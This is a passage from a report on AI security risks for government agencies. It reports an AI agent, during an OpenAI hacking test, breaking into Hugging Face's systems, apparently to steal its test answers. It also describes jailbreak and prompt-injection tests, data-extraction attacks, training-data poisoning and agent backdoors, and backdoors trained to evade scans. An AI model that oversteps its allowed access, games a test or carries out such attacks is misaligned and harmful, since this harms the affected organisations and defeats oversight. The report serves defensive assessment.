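The jailbreak figures are more useful than the ratio of 12, which could mean 0.5% against 6% or 4% against 48%, and an agency would treat those cases differently. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the same release that the results show why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The experiment can't support a claim that broad, since DeepSeek was the only foreign developer in it. It does support the narrower view that an agency shouldn't have built an agent on those DeepSeek models, regardless of whether the law allowed it.

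CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much Chinese models can differ. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. CAISI gave the model tools, along with invented office emails, calendar entries and documents that contained hidden attacks. From 31 public attacks, CAISI picked the best one for each situation using one set of scenarios, then measured it on another set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

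CAISI then had a program search for attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted for more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models, which included versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 with their public safeguards switched on. The tailored test covered only one malicious task and one attack route, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. An agency that read only the public-attack result, a success rate of zero, would not have learned how the model performs against tailored attacks.

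For open-weight models, resistance to jailbreaks matters less than resistance to hijacking. CAISI notes that anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can remove the model's refusals altogether. An agency that hosts such a model still needs it to resist hijacking through hostile emails, because the outsider who writes them can't modify the agency's copy.

Competition results date quickly. The newest OpenAI model in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed was GPT-5.1, and by August 2026 agencies could already use GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed the attacks they had collected, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but one would expect a model trained later to resist last year's attacks better. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with new scenarios, five times between the first quarter and August of 2026, according to the *Beam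 Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also opened a three-week bounty for attacks on complete agent products, which should be closer to what agencies install.

### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, tried to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok using ordinary public access, without telling the developers. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about mass casualties and two to one about economic damage, then tried to obtain information that would help a malicious person plan an attack. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four provided such information, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators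 got past them with common techniques. GAO checked the material through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which result. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* adds that some answers contained errors and that GAO neither tested every instruction nor claimed that a real attack would succeed.

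GAO examined commercial products, so no agency responded, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO made no recommendations. All four companies responded that their products had improved since. Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline showing what a person could find without a chatbot, and that four products can't be compared on two scenarios. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO agreed that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparisons between platforms. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and said that the model generally refused more, but GAO did not verify this.

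Anthropic's objection about the baseline is sound. GAO showed that a determined person can get past the safeguards of all four products, but not that the products make an attack easier than a search engine does. Agencies can still make limited use of the finding. Some users will probably get a public chatbot built on one of these models to break its rules, so its designers should not give it information that would do harm if it came out.

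### Taking data or the model out through its answers

An attacker can sometimes extract what the model learned by prompting it. The benefits agency's contractor fine-tuned the assistant on old emails and decisions, and models memorise some of their training text, especially passages that are unusual or appear many times. If the attacker types the opening of a standard decision letter, the model may continue with a real claimant's name and circumstances. The contractor can reduce this risk by removing names and duplicates before training, or by adding carefully measured noise during training, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Keeping case details out of training and looking them up when needed would be safer still, because ordinary code can check who is entitled to see a file.

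Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it wasn't. The attacker therefore needs a way to measure the probability the model assigns to a given letter, and compares it with the probability from a model that wasn't trained on that letter. An unusually large gap suggests that the letter was in the training data. For the benefits agency, a positive result reveals that someone has claimed benefits.

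The strength of that evidence depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose a hypothetical test catches half of the people in the examples and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If the attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the examples, he gets 50 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only about a third of the people flagged are in the examples. But a former partner who already thinks there is a 50% chance that one woman's letter is in the examples can be 98% sure after a flag. An average accuracy figure would not show this second case. Nasr and colleagues mention defences against membership inference among those that simple attacks later broke.

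An attacker can also copy the model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, which is called model extraction. He never sees the original weights, and the copy is usually weaker outside the topics he asked about, but it gives him a cheap substitute on which he can practise attacks in private. This is worrying because the transfer results show that attacks can work across models from different companies, and they would presumably transfer more easily from a close imitation to the original. Limits on the number of queries slow the copying, but each question can look like normal use, and an attacker can spread the questions across many accounts.

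The Gray Swan contests and CAISI's hijacking tests did not measure these attacks, so the agency can't use their numbers to estimate how likely its fine-tuning examples are to leak. The contractor is best placed to find out, because it has the examples and can check whether the model repeats them.

### From the laboratory to the agency's own system

Laboratory tests leave out most of the features particular to an agency's system. The emails are synthetic, short and mostly tidy, while a real case file may hold scanned letters, several languages and ten years of notes. The simulated users never become suspicious of an odd reply or approve a change without reading it. The settings also differ. Dziemian and colleagues switched off most models' extended reasoning to make the comparison fair. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the hosted version might behave differently. GAO tested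 consumer products, not the versions that agencies buy.

These differences can make an agency safer or less safe than the test suggests. An attack that succeeds in AgentDojo may achieve nothing if the assistant's account can open only the sender's file. An agency that adds a badly written instruction or an extra tool may be vulnerable to an attack that failed in AgentDojo.

Three of the security controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue apply most directly to the model.

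- **SI-10, information input validation,** requires the system to check that its inputs are valid. A program can check a postcode against a list. For a letter it can limit the length, refuse some file types, strip out hidden text and run a classifier, but nobody can write down what a valid letter may say.
- **SI-4, system monitoring,** requires the agency to watch for attacks and signs of them. For the assistant, the logs should also show when one sender keeps trying. Good monitoring helps by reducing k, the number of tries an attacker gets.
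- **CA-8, penetration testing,** has skilled testers attack the system as it really runs. NIST's starting set includes it only for high-impact systems, so the benefits agency, with its moderate rating, would have to add it.

CA-8, the penetration testing control, comes closest to bridging the gap between laboratory tests and agency practice, provided that the testers know the defences and can adapt their attacks to them. A test that replays a public list of attacks would repeat the mistake behind CAISI's 11% attack success rate.

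None of these controls sets an acceptable attack success rate. NIST wrote them for every kind of system, and they mostly name an activity and let the agency decide how often to do it and on which components. A single limit would also mean little without a description of the attacker, because attacks on the same model and tasks succeeded 11% or 81% of the time depending on who wrote them. A rate that is tolerable when attacks misfile mail is also far too high when they release a hidden address. The authorizing official has to judge the remaining risk without a NIST limit to compare it against.

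The official could set her own limit on how often one harmful action may succeed in a fixed number of attempts by testers who know the defences. She might require that none of 1,000 hostile emails gets the assistant to send out another claimant's file. Even if all 1,000 failed, the test would show only that the success rate is probably below 0.3%, which at a hundred hostile emails a day could still mean a leak every three or four days. To prevent that action she should rely on access limits in ordinary code, and use the tests to find out what else can go wrong.

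## Poisoning experiments and the supply chain for data and models

The testers and contestants in those experiments could not change the models. Someone who can alter a model's training data or replace its weights file can change the model before the agency runs it, and the agency's own tests may find nothing wrong.

### How poison gets in and what the model learns from it

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage takes in text from different people. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights to better predict the next token in text that comes mostly from the web. An attacker can add to that text by publishing pages, or by buying expired domains that appear on a published list of training pages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and others, estimates that buying enough of these domains to poison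 a list often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. Wikipedia releases snapshots twice a month on a known schedule, so an edit made just before a snapshot can end up in training sets even if volunteers remove it an hour later. The guidance cites an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

The benefits agency's contractor fine-tunes the model on old emails and decisions that the agency provided. Each example pairs a claimant's email with a decision, so an outsider can put text into the training set by writing to the agency. Only someone at the agency or the contractor can alter the decisions.

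Many developers then train the model on feedback. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, and training shifts the model towards replies like it. An attacker can poison this stage by reversing some of the marks. If the agency passed caseworkers' ratings of the assistant's drafts to its contractor, an attacker could start doing this with a few stolen caseworker accounts.

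Suppose 300 of the old emails end with the same odd phrase, and a corrupt engineer has changed the decision on each to an approval. Many of these claims are weak, so the model at first predicts refusals, which don't match the changed decisions. Training then strengthens whatever would have predicted an approval. The phrase is the only thing the 300 emails share and other emails lack, so the model learns to link it with approval. Training on ordinary emails does little to weaken the link, because they never contain the phrase.

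Accuracy tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger phrase. If the contractor checks the model on 2,000 clean emails, the backdoor never activates and the model scores the same as an unpoisoned one. Testers have no realistic chance of guessing the phrase, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. Testing on emails held out from the same poisoned data could even raise the model's score, because the model would agree with the altered decisions.

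### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues at UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as a percentage, such as control of 0.1% of the training text. On that view, large models are fairly safe, since 0.1% of a huge dataset is more than most attackers could write.

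The experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each trained from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on double that amount of text. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and three runs of every combination produced 72 models. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text (up to 1,000 characters), a trigger phrase, and then several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor, harmless in itself, was for the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

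Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of text that a model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, given the ones before it, and a rise of 50 already means visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

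The group repeated the test with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights. The number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the group had mixed in the poisoned samples.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than frontier models, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. If 420,000 tokens were also enough to poison the 11-trillion-token training run mentioned earlier, they would make up about 0.000004% of the text, but nobody has shown that they would be enough at that size. Souly and colleagues add that they did not check whether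 their pre-training backdoors survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, or test more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a malicious action.

### A harmful backdoor in an agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference feedback and final training on real tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's address.

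The experiment tested two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was the company name Anthropic in a file path, which the victim's own computer would supply. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the malicious command.

| Model size (weights) | Success with the company name in a file path | Success with the rare string |
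|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 tries makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on one try. If every try had the same, independent chance of success, a rate of about 8% per try would be enough to give 92.7%, though the true average could be higher because some prompts work better than others. An attacker whose trigger turns up in everyday work doesn't need a high rate per try. The rare string did much worse, which is somewhat reassuring because filters find that kind of trigger most easily.

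Ordinary tests again did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and without the trigger the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% means 100 million tokens, about 240 times the poison in the 250-document attack. They also tested a rate of 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, and the 4-billion-weight model still sometimes ran the command. So the small amount of poison that reliably produced gibberish produces a harmful action only some of the time, at least in models of this size. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, which Hu and colleagues regard as a warning for frontier models. But all three of their models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, and a frontier model would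 be trained on far more clean text.

Both groups put the poison directly into the training text. Real developers first remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and neither experiment shows how many documents an attacker would have to publish for 250 to get through. This filtering would probably remove many gibberish documents. Hu and colleagues' more successful poison would be harder to filter out because it was ordinary technical prose that mentioned the trigger and the command as if they were a normal procedure.

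### Poisoned examples and poisoned feedback

The benefits agency's contractor works with thousands of examples rather than billions of tokens, so an attacker has far less text to write. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference to the attack. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service.

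This undercuts advice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. Outnumbering may work against poison that only spreads errors, because clean examples of the same kind contradict it, but it works poorly against a backdoor, because no clean example contains the trigger. The slow weakening of the backdoor in the language-switching test suggests that training on clean data after the poison is more promising, but the developer would have to know which data was clean.

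Several papers from 2026 measured the effects of small fine-tuning attacks. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, made models insert mentions of a chosen entity into their output for one type of task. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and its success rate exceeded 70% in at least one configuration for 11 of the 12 models. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the originals on three standard benchmarks. An assistant poisoned this way could recommend a particular fee-charging adviser in every letter about appeals and write all its other letters properly. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data raised attack success from 0% to over 80% for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

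The evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Poisoning 2% of the examples that taught refusal gave a success rate above 90%, but later training on clean preference feedback disabled the backdoor. Hu and colleagues applied the same kind of training, with preferences from the same public collection, and their success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. A likely explanation is that the feedback was about harmful requests, so it corrected the behaviour that the first backdoor produced but had little effect on an agent's choice of commands. If so, a developer's safety training gives the benefits agency little protection against a backdoor that approves claims.

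Defenders can instead remove suspicious examples before training, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned data that can survive such filtering. The paper also notes that mixing in clean data weakens the attack only if the defender has enough trusted data. The benefits agency is better placed than most to supply trusted data because it holds the original emails and decisions in its own records, and the contractor's copy should match them.

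### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) released research that could support a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce text that it has memorised, picks out unusual strings, checks them against three known signs of a backdoor and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but it requires the model's files, so it does not work on proprietary models such as the benefits agency's main model.

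The method also depends on the model reproducing the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 passages that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor.

Other detectors monitor the model's internal signals while it processes a request. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scores these methods by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The leading methods all scored above 0.94 on a simple, well-learned trigger, but those that rely on the model's internal representations had more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context.

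*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that looks only at a model's weights, without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker trained the model to evade the scan, it identified none in 16 attempts, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Defences against prompt injection show the same pattern, doing well until someone targets them specifically. A scan is still worth running on any weights the agency can obtain, since plenty of attackers won't bother to adapt, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the effectiveness of such tools can be hard to verify.

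### Stored models, borrowed names and adapters

An attacker can also tamper with a stored model instead of interfering with its training. Developers share models through public hubs, which are websites where anyone can upload and download weights and datasets. The benefits agency does not download its main model, but its contractor may well download a small classifier or a ready-made dataset from a hub.

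**Unsafe file formats.** Some common formats for saving a model store instructions for rebuilding it along with its weights. Loading the file runs those instructions, so a malicious file can run code on the contractor's machine before anyone uses the model. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends formats that cannot contain executable code and loading options that accept only weights, and finds that these rarely have significant drawbacks. It also reports 2025 research in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. A safe format can still carry a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights themselves. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights for another program to reassemble. Pruning or fine-tuning the model may break up the pieces, with some loss of performance.

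**Re-registered names.** A program usually fetches a model from a hub by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register the name, the new owner can upload a different model, and old programs will fetch it without any error. Training sets that link to expired web domains have the same weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate lists a related trick in which attackers publish software under names that people confuse with real ones. The contractor can avoid both attacks by specifying the exact version by its hash, a kind of checksum, and working from a stored copy.

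**Tampered adapters.** An adapter is a small file of changes to a model's weights that suits a base model to one task. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of these files, that people often use them after only a quick check, and that poisoned training data reliably puts backdoors in them. An agency can therefore have a base model from a careful developer and still get a backdoor from a stranger's adapter for writing formal letters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes screening adapters by their weights alone. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), cites an earlier detector of this type that caught none of the backdoors made by one newer attack, which didn't require the adapter's original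 training data. Since a contractor can train an adapter on the agency's own emails, the agency seldom has a good reason to take one from an unknown account.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the best-known public hub. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the company's systems during an internal OpenAI test of the agent's hacking ability. When Hugging Face published its first report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not yet know whose model was responsible. By the end of the month the press was attributing the attack to OpenAI's models, as in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

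The intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset. The company's servers process the datasets that users upload, and two flaws allowed this one to run code on a processing machine. The intrusion then reached several internal server clusters, a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face has since closed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Agencies that take in outside data face a similar risk, because a malicious dataset can compromise the computer that opens it even if no model is trained on it.

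Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. It also verified that its published software packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) were clean. It later reported more definitely, in a timeline summarized in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets whose names suggested a link to the test, and the only customer records were operational data about search queries.

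These findings are the company's own, although outside forensic specialists worked on the investigation. They are good news partly because Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the answers to its test. An intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor would have looked for credentials that allow changes to popular models, and the published findings do not establish how far such an intruder would have got.

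A checksum does not fully protect users, because whoever can replace a model on a hub may also be able to replace the checksum shown beside it. The contractor needs a reference that an intruder on the hub cannot tamper with. Either a digital signature made with a key the developer keeps elsewhere or a hash the contractor recorded when it first tested the file would work.

### Two sets of official guidance

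The guidance that gives the poisoning prices is for organisations that use AI in their operations, including US civilian agencies and owners of national security systems. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. For the first two, it recommends that organisations record where data came from, hash each dataset, have whoever changes the data sign the change, and keep the history in a log that nobody can edit. It also recommends stopping a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

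Drift is the gradual change of real inputs away from the training data. If Parliament or Congress creates a new benefit, the assistant will receive emails unlike any in its training data and its answers will get worse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest that slow change is more likely to be drift and sudden change more likely to be tampering. This rule is reasonable for crude poisoning but doesn't help detect backdoors, because a backdoored model's scores don't change until someone uses the trigger.

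The second document is the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on the whole supply chain for AI, including models, software and outside services. The directorate first published it in October 2025. The NSA and the other partner agencies joined the expanded version, which the NSA lists among its own guidance with the date 13 March 2026. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the additions include advice to quarantine outside data on isolated systems and scan it before use, and to test a model's performance at the start and at intervals. Quarantine addresses the problem that Hugging Face had. Performance testing helps detect drift, but the experiments above show that it reveals little about a backdoor.

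The directorate also reports that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have fallen victim, but it names none of them and describes no incident. The experiments show only that poisoning works under stated conditions, so they can't confirm these attacks.

### What the agency can do when the vendor keeps its data secret

Four controls from SP 800-53 apply most directly to the training pipeline. NIST's starting set for a moderate system includes three of them, SR-3, SI-7 and SA-10, but the benefits agency would have to add the fourth, SR-4 on provenance, itself. SP 800-218A, which NIST published in 2024 as a companion to its general guide on secure software, recommends practices for developing AI models. These include checking training data for signs of poisoning before use and recording which data has no known origin.

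| Control or practice | What it requires | What the agency can do itself | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-3, supply chain controls and processes | A process for finding and reducing weaknesses among suppliers | List every supplier, download and adapter, and write security duties into contracts | Answers about the vendor's own suppliers |
| SR-4, provenance | A record of where components and data came from and who changed them | Keep this record for the fine-tuning examples and for anything from a hub | The sources of the pre-training data |
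| SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Tools that detect unauthorised changes | Hash and sign the examples, adapters and any weights it stores | Assurance that the hosted weights are the ones the vendor tested |
| SA-10, developer configuration management | Developers record and control changes to what they build | Require it of the contractor | A record of changes to the hosted model |
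| SP 800-218A | Secure practices throughout model development | Have the contractor follow them when fine-tuning | A statement, with evidence, that the vendor follows them |

Nearly everything about the commercial model itself falls in the last column. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise buyers to ask the developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data, and to be cautious about models without that assurance. A vendor could honestly certify this without having found 250 poisoned documents in its data. Full disclosure would not help the agency much, because it can't search trillions of tokens. It would do better to ask how the vendor filters web data, how it tests for backdoors and how quickly it would report one. It should also put the right to audit into the contract, as the Australian Signals Directorate suggests. A large customer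 such as GSA could probably get better answers than one benefits agency.

The agency does own the fine-tuning data, so its staff can compare the contractor's copy with the original records. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and would expose the 300 decisions that the corrupt engineer altered. Staff can also search for unusual phrases that recur in emails with the same outcome. That would catch outsiders who had agreed to put the same phrase into strong claims so that the model would learn to associate it with approval, even though every decision was correct.

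The contractor could also train two versions on different parts of the examples and compare their decisions on the same new emails. The Australian Signals Directorate considers such methods too demanding for lower-risk systems, but training on a few thousand emails takes little time. Splitting the emails by year would work better than splitting them at random, because a random split would put the attackers' emails in both parts.

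## Vulnerability reports on the servers that run the model

The servers that run a finished model need protection even if its training data has been checked. Most of what outsiders know about these servers comes from vulnerability reports. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, then publishes the details once a fix exists. MITRE maintains a public register that gives each flaw an identifier beginning with CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and most flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10.

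### One request through the servers

When the claimant who has moved house sends her email, the agency's code sends the whole prompt, including her case file, over an encrypted connection to the model service. There, a program called a gateway checks the agency's API key (a secret string that identifies the customer), enforces usage limits and passes the request on. Anyone who copied the key could send requests in the agency's name.

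The serving software queues the request and runs it through the model alongside other customers' requests, because the chips are most efficient when they process many at once. If the model is too big for one chip, several processes each run a part of it and exchange messages. An intruder on these servers may find the passwords for the storage the weights came from, as well as the prompts and weights themselves.

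The serving software usually runs in a container, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. The operating system keeps containers apart, but all the containers on a machine normally share the system's core, the kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine. The model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), whose own memory holds the weights and a cache of intermediate results for tokens the model has already read. Many services keep these results for a while to reuse them, since thousands of requests may begin with the same instructions.

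The gateway and the serving software also write logs. GPU memory holds only recent requests, but a log of full prompts may hold a year of claimants' letters, perhaps on a less secure machine.

### Flaws that give an intruder the machine

The Container Toolkit from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, lets containers use GPUs. *NVIDIAScape*, a July 2025 report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a way to escape the container. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a setup program on the host machine with administrator rights. That program took some of its settings from the container, so whoever built the container could make the program load their own code, which then ran outside the container with the same rights.

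The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. On a service where customers run their own containers on shared GPUs, one malicious customer could have stolen or altered every other customer's data and models on the same machine. NVIDIA warned in an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker might also take the service down. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, and operators who couldn't update immediately could disable the faulty setup step.

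Wiz had disclosed a similar escape from the same toolkit the year before. It had also used escapes of this kind to reach customer data at two hosting companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz concludes that containers are a weak barrier and that services with many customers need a stronger one as well, such as virtual machines, each of which has its own operating system. Wiz sells cloud security, but the repeated escapes support its advice.

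Other flaws in 2025 were in the serving software itself. An error message in NVIDIA's Triton, a program for serving models, disclosed the internal name of a block of shared memory. With that name, an outsider could use an ordinary Triton feature to read and write to the block, and then take over the server without logging in. NVIDIA released a fix that August.

Several serving frameworks shared a flaw because their developers had copied code from one another. Their processes exchanged messages in a Python format that, like the unsafe model files in the previous section, can carry instructions as well as data, and the receiving process did not check who had sent the messages. An attacker who could reach the right network port could therefore run code on the server. Developers can fix this by switching to a plain data format, but a fix in one project does not fix the copies in other projects.

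Researchers found and demonstrated all of these flaws, but that doesn't show that criminals have used them. MITRE's (2025) public record of the Container Toolkit flaw includes an assessment by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which directs the security of US civilian agencies. CISA rated the flaw's technical impact as total but listed no exploitation. It made the assessment one day after Wiz published its findings, so the assessment doesn't rule out later attacks.

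There is better evidence of real attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen. In May 2025, CISA added a Langflow flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists only flaws that CISA has evidence attackers have used. Anyone who could reach an unpatched Langflow server could submit code to a function that was meant only to check it but also ran it. Langflow doesn't run the model, but it often stores the keys to the models and databases it connects.

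The best-documented attack of 2026 on this kind of infrastructure is the breach at Hugging Face. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got in through previously unknown flaws, which even a fully patched server would have had.

### Leaks between customers who share hardware

Some attackers never break into the server. They learn about other customers from side effects such as timing, or disturb them through shared hardware.

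**Timing of cached prompts.** A service replies faster when the start of a prompt is already in its cache. If customers share one cache, an attacker can send a guess and time the reply, and a fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Researchers have measured these timing differences on commercial services. The guess has to match from the first token, so the attacker must know everything that comes before the part he is guessing. If he knows every word of a standard letter except a date of birth, he has about 22,000 dates to try over a 60-year range. The service also caches each guess, so he gets only one clean measurement per date, and network delays may blur it.

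A provider can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, with some loss of efficiency. The benefits agency is fairly safe even without separate caches, because an outsider doesn't know its exact instructions and the claimant's case file comes before her email in the prompt.

**Patterns in encrypted traffic.** Encryption hides the words of a reply but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Many chatbots send each token as soon as the model produces it, so someone watching the network can see roughly how long each word is. Researchers have trained programs to guess a conversation's topic from these patterns, and several providers have since added random padding to hide them. A program that is accurate in a balanced test may still be unreliable for rare topics. If one conversation in 10,000 is about domestic violence, a program that wrongly flags one in 1,000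 of the others raises about ten false alarms for every conversation it correctly flags. The benefits assistant sends its replies as complete emails, so it doesn't leak information in this way, but a public chatbot on the agency's website might.

**Memory faults.** Reading the same rows of a memory chip over and over can disturb the neighbouring rows and flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. A single flip can ruin a weight. A common 16-bit format stores a number as

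value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F)

where E is an exponent of five bits and F is a fraction. A weight of 0.01 has E = 8. Flipping the top bit of E adds 16, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, and turns 0.01 into about 655. In 2025 researchers used this effect on an NVIDIA graphics card to wreck the accuracy of image classifiers. The attacker needs to run his own program on the same GPU as the victim, and the demonstration required error correction to be off. Error-correcting memory repairs single flips but uses some memory and speed. A hosted service that accepts only text gives an attacker no way to run such a program, so the risk falls mainly on agencies that rent time on shared GPUs.

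### Counting exposed servers

An employee who wants to try an open-weight model can install a program such as Ollama on an office machine in a few minutes. Ollama does not ask for a password. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the network, and a badly written firewall rule can then open it to the internet.

Security companies look for such servers by trying every address in the internet's older addressing scheme, which has about 4.3 billion. One computer can try them all on a single port within a day. The scanner contacts the port that the software normally uses and checks for the reply characteristic of that software. These scans have found thousands of model servers that respond to anyone who connects.

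The method counts addresses, so an office whose address changes every week could appear 40 times in a total gathered over 40 weeks. It misses servers on unusual ports or behind a gateway, and it may include decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. It also can't reliably identify a server's owner, because the register of addresses often lists only an internet provider or a cloud company. The totals therefore don't show how many government servers are exposed.

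CISA is in a better position to find out. Under its June directive on patching, agencies must identify their publicly exposed systems, let CISA scan them and confirm their exposed addresses every quarter (CISA, 2026). But an agency's list may omit a test server that an employee set up and forgot.

### Stealing the weights

The developer keeps the weights of the benefits agency's main model, but the agency might run a smaller open-weight model as a fallback. If the contractor fine-tuned the smaller model on old case emails, a thief who copied it could search it at leisure for claimants' details that it had memorised. The thief could copy the file from a hijacked server, a storage account, a backup or a discarded disk. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* therefore includes tracking and destroying old hardware, along with guards, badges and 90 days of access records for the rooms that hold the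 machines.

Encrypting the stored weights protects them if someone steals the disk, but not if an intruder controls the server, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. RAND also recommends secure enclaves, which protect data while the processor works on it (confidential computing). The processor encrypts a protected program's memory so that even the host's administrators can't read it. The processor also signs a statement of which software is running, and a separate key server releases the decryption key only if the statement matches an approved version.

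If each customer had a protected virtual machine, an attacker who escaped a container would still be inside his own virtual machine. Confidential computing does much less against a flaw like Triton's, because the attacker takes over the approved program, which can already read the weights.

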